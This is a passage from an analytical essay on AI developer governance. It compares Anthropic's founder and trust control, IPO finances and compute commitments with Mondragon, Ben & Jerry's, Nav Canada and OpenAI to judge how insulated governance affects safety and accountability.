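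Each side claimed to be protecting the public. The Pentagon could argue that elected officials and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not have a veto. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

The demand was closer to control than to accountability, because the Pentagon used its power as a customer to change what the company would permit. In such a dispute, either side's position could serve the public interest.

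Anthropic held out against political pressure, and no official could replace its leaders, so the case supports the rival claim that insulation can protect a safety commitment. It does not show that insulation caused the refusal. The leaders may have refused because they believed in the restrictions, and a conventional company might have done the same if it feared losing staff or customers. Anthropic's structure also did not stop it from weakening its pause pledge in February under competitive pressure.

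### Public trust and the stock market

Most Americans had little confidence in companies' use of AI even before these incidents. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Asked how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 59% answered "not too much" or "none at all". Some 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

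These answers cannot show whether the events of 2026 reduced trust. The question also covered any company that used AI, so someone worried about a bank's loan software could have given the same answer as someone worried about OpenAI. A better survey would name the developers and repeat the question after a major incident. It would also ask what people knew about each company's governance, because few have probably heard of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

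Investors were much more confident. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, 34% above the offer price, four months after the company disclosed its first break-ins. Investors may still have seen danger in the incidents but expected most of the harm from a future accident to fall on other people. If so, the expectation that kept the share price high is also a reason the public needs protection.

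The courts may impose consequences that investors have not. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The groups may struggle to prove that anyone has been injured, because the harm has not yet occurred. But if the case reaches pre-trial discovery, the developers could have to produce documents that no invited reviewer has seen.

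## Differences in ownership and stakes that limit the comparison

Most of the evidence on insular governance comes from organisations that differ from an AI developer in who owns them, how much money they need and who suffers when they fail. The table compares Anthropic with Mondragon (a federation of worker cooperatives), a mission board and an air traffic control company. Mondragon's capital figures are calculated from its *Annual Report 2025*, and Anthropic's from thezvi's summary of its listing documents.

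| | Mondragon | Ben & Jerry's, until 2025 | Nav Canada | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes, and by what rule | Members of each cooperative, one vote each | Nine of 11 directors, who elected one another by majority | Airlines, government, unions and private aviation name ten of 15 directors | Founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and the Trust elects four of seven directors |
| Who supplies capital | Members, from their own stakes and retained profits, and lenders | Unilever, the only shareholder | Lenders, whom it repays from charges on airlines | Investors, including suppliers such as Google and Amazon |
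| Capital per worker | About €36,500 invested per industrial worker over five years | Unilever paid $326m for the whole company in 2000 | About C$250,000, at the 1996 purchase price | About $26.6m raised by June 2026 |
| Who bears the worst harm | Workers at dangerous machines, and users of faulty products | Customers who eat contaminated food | Passengers, crews and people on the ground | Potentially anyone |
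| Can outsiders refuse exposure? | Customers can, but a factory's neighbours cannot | Yes, by not buying | Passengers can, but people on the ground cannot | Customers can, but other people cannot |
| Can the harm be reversed? | Lost savings sometimes, deaths never | A decision about sales can be, a death cannot | Delays can be, deaths cannot | Many computer break-ins can be, a catastrophe cannot |
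| Which regulator can stop operations | Labour inspectors, where work is dangerous | The US Food and Drug Administration, where food is unsafe | Transport Canada, by suspending its certificate | No American licensing body, but the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU |

### The money behind each worker

The capital figures are only a rough guide to scale because they measure different things. Nav Canada's figure is the C$1.5bn it paid for the whole system, divided by roughly 6,000 staff. The highest and lowest figures are easier to compare because both cover about five years. Mondragon's industrial cooperatives invested €984m in that time and had 26,975 workers in 2025. Anthropic, which started in 2021, had raised $141.1bn by June 2026 and had about 5,300 staff that September. Per worker, Anthropic raised roughly 600 times as much as Mondragon's cooperatives invested.

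Anthropic still had $131.7bn of the money it raised, so the total raised is a poor measure of how much it needed. This implies it had used only about $9.4bn, or $1.8m per employee, which is still around 40 times the Mondragon figure.

The gap will widen if Anthropic keeps its promises to suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is $169m per employee. About $69.8bn of it, or $13.2m per employee, is due within 12 months. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee was about $6.6m, and Mondragon's sales per worker were about €159,000.

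Other reports give different totals. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* counted at least $518bn with six partners, while Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9bn. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that such totals are not interchangeable, because some include conditional spending. The lowest total comes to $98m per employee.

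These bills affect how freely a board can act on a safety concern. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518bn either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the computing power. If the company stopped selling its models for six months, it would still owe around $35bn, assuming the first year's payments were evenly spread. It had enough cash in September to survive that, but a longer pause would be much harder. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103bn a year once suppliers deliver, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

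The commitments have not ruled out caution. According to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. But delaying one model while continuing to sell the others costs far less than stopping sales.

Mondragon's industrial cooperatives face much less pressure of this kind. They earned €251.5m in 2025 and invested €220m, so in principle they could have funded the year's investment without outside money.

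### Findings about selection and information

The research that applies best to AI developers is on how closed groups choose their members and handle information, because these mechanisms do not depend on who owns the organisation. At both NASA, which had no shareholders, and Boeing, which had many, an engineer's warning failed to reach anyone with independent power to act on it. The polluting plants in Gujarat controlled what the regulator learned by choosing their auditors. An AI developer that recruits people for their commitment to its mission and invites its own evaluators has reason to expect both problems.

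Neither staff nor founders controlled NASA or Boeing, so the comparison supports only a warning about closed sources of information. A founder-controlled company may or may not have such sources.

Staff at AI developers may also be less able to notice dangers. According to Mint, Anthropic's own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Nobody can review that much more code with the same care. The inquiries into Columbia and the 737 MAX could find an insider who had seen the danger. If AI systems do most of the work, there may be no such person, although a company can also use AI systems to look for faults.

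AI developers could reproduce only part of the success of peer inspection at American nuclear plants. They could copy the visits and the private grades, and they have a similar reason to worry about one another's accidents. But nuclear companies took their peers' advice more seriously because a public regulator could close a plant, and no American body has equivalent power over an AI developer.

### Survival, pay and hired labour

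The survival advantage that Burdín found in Uruguay came from worker-controlled service firms, which need little equipment. A company that owes $69.8bn within a year should not be expected to have the same advantage. Its survival depends mainly on its revenue and on investors' willingness to supply more money, and giving staff a vote would not directly change either.

Cooperatives also protect jobs by cutting their members' pay when demand falls. At Anthropic, pay is too small a part of the costs for this to work. If each of the 5,300 employees cost $1m a year and they all worked for nothing, the company would save $5.3bn, less than 8% of what it owes suppliers over the same period.

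Ben-Ner's theory of hired labour fits AI developers no better, because in it members share the profit equally and employees get none. Staff at AI developers typically receive shares, so a newcomer is usually an owner from the start, but with a much smaller stake than someone who joined earlier. The conflict is between large and small shareholders rather than between members and employees.

Votes are even more unequal. In a cooperative of 5,300 people, seven founders would have 0.13% of the votes, whereas Anthropic's seven have a majority of the general vote. A cooperative member normally loses her vote when she leaves the firm and takes her money out, but Mint reports that an Anthropic founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock held at the listing before losing a say over the founders' share. Each founder planned to sell about $250m of stock in the listing.

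This separation of votes from money could make an organisation safer or less safe. A founder who has given away most of her shares but kept control gains little from a profitable but dangerous release, which should make it easier to refuse. She also loses little money if a disaster wipes out the company. Studies of cooperatives cannot show which effect is stronger, because their members' votes and incomes are rarely separated in this way.

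### Boycotts and lost custom

People who disliked a decision by Ben & Jerry's could buy another ice cream, and pension funds could sell Unilever's shares. Both had heard about the decision and could respond before it took effect. People harmed by a rare disaster have no such opportunity. Many were never customers, and those who were can stop buying only after the harm has occurred.

Customers have some influence over an AI developer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company would find it hard to ignore a joint threat to leave. Thezvi links the company's slower growth that summer partly to customers' dislike of some of its models. But those customers were reacting to the quality of a product they used every day, and a small chance of catastrophe is much harder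 to notice.

Even if a company lost many of its customers after a disaster, it would bear only part of the risk it creates. In the earlier example, a release has a 1% chance of causing $50bn of harm, so the expected harm is $500m. If the disaster cost the developer a tenth of its revenue for a year, it would lose about $6.8bn at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, which makes the expected loss $68m. That is less than 14% of the expected harm, and the share would be smaller if nobody could trace the disaster to the company.

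A shortage of computing power weakens boycotts further. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available. As long as that continues, the company can sell any capacity a protesting customer gives up to another customer who is waiting for it. Boycotts could gain force when the new data centres open, because Anthropic would then have very large fixed costs and would need as many customers as possible to cover them.

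Competition also changes what a refusal achieves. If Ben & Jerry's stops selling in a disputed territory, it keeps its name out of that territory even if another brand replaces it. But if an AI developer withholds a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one, the public faces much the same danger. Fried and Reiter therefore expect little public benefit from guardians at only one or two AI companies. They may be too pessimistic about a company that is well ahead, because its delay could give others months to prepare.

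### Three companies of one kind

Fried and Reiter count only three companies whose guardians have power over investors with sharply opposed interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The number is small partly because their definition excludes Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors for the guardians to override, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the mission depends on profit.

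These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove most of the companies where such control has lasted. A reader who counted every business with self-appointed people at the top would include Denmark's many foundation-owned companies and conclude that the arrangement usually works. The narrower group contains two companies with fully protected guardians, and both had a public crisis.

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both had a crisis, but two cases are weak evidence of how often such companies do. Even if only 22% of them ever had one, there would be about a 5% chance that two picked at random would both have one. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years before its crisis, whereas OpenAI went less than five after it began taking investors' money. An average of those two periods would be almost useless for predicting how long a third company might go without a crisis.

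The three companies also differ in ways that could explain what happened to them. Ben & Jerry's had one owner, which could settle with the licensee on its own authority. OpenAI's board depended on staff who had been offered jobs elsewhere. OpenAI also inherited its guardians from its origins as a nonprofit rather than choosing them to reassure anyone. Anthropic gave its guardians a majority of board seats but did not fully protect them from removal.

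OpenAI's past may not be a good guide to its future conduct. Fried and Reiter doubt that its guardians will harm investors again in the near future. Its rivals have caught up, so holding back would protect the public less than it might have in 2023, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. The Foundation's directors also have a new reason to want profits, since they can give the Foundation's share to causes they favour.

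### The missing case

The most direct way to test whether staff power makes a developer of dangerous technology less accountable would be to study one that its workers fully control. In the nearest cases, either the technology is not dangerous or the workers do not have full control.

Some of Mondragon's cooperatives make car components, and others do precision machining for the aerospace industry. A fault in these parts could kill someone. But other manufacturers design the finished cars and aircraft and have to satisfy the safety regulators, so the cooperatives do not make the main decisions about risk. The cooperatives are also not fully worker-controlled, because in 2025 about 36% of Mondragon's industrial workforce was at plants outside Spain, where the cooperatives have mostly hired employees instead of admitting members.

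Cooperative AI projects also exist, but they are small. *Cooperative AI?*, by Scholz and Tortorici, mentions models for regional languages and for forecasting on small farms. A bad harvest forecast can ruin a farmer but cannot cause a catastrophe. Scholz and Tortorici want cooperatives to play a much larger part in AI but accept that the industry's demand for resources effectively keeps them out. Cooperatives depend heavily on their members' money, and few groups of workers could find $26.6m each.

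If worker-controlled developers do not exist because they cannot raise enough capital, their absence is not evidence of whether one would be safe. Scholz and Tortorici suggest sharing governance between cooperatives, public institutions and grassroots movements, which would bring in public money but end full worker control.

Anthropic's listing showed that investors will supply vast sums without getting control, so a worker-controlled company could in principle sell non-voting shares too. Investors might trust it less, however, because workers could vote to pay themselves more at investors' expense, whereas founders who own the same kind of stock as investors gain when its value rises. If 5,300 workers each took an extra $1m a year, shareholders would lose $5.3bn a year. Investors would probably ask for a veto over pay before investing, and the workers would then no longer be fully in control.
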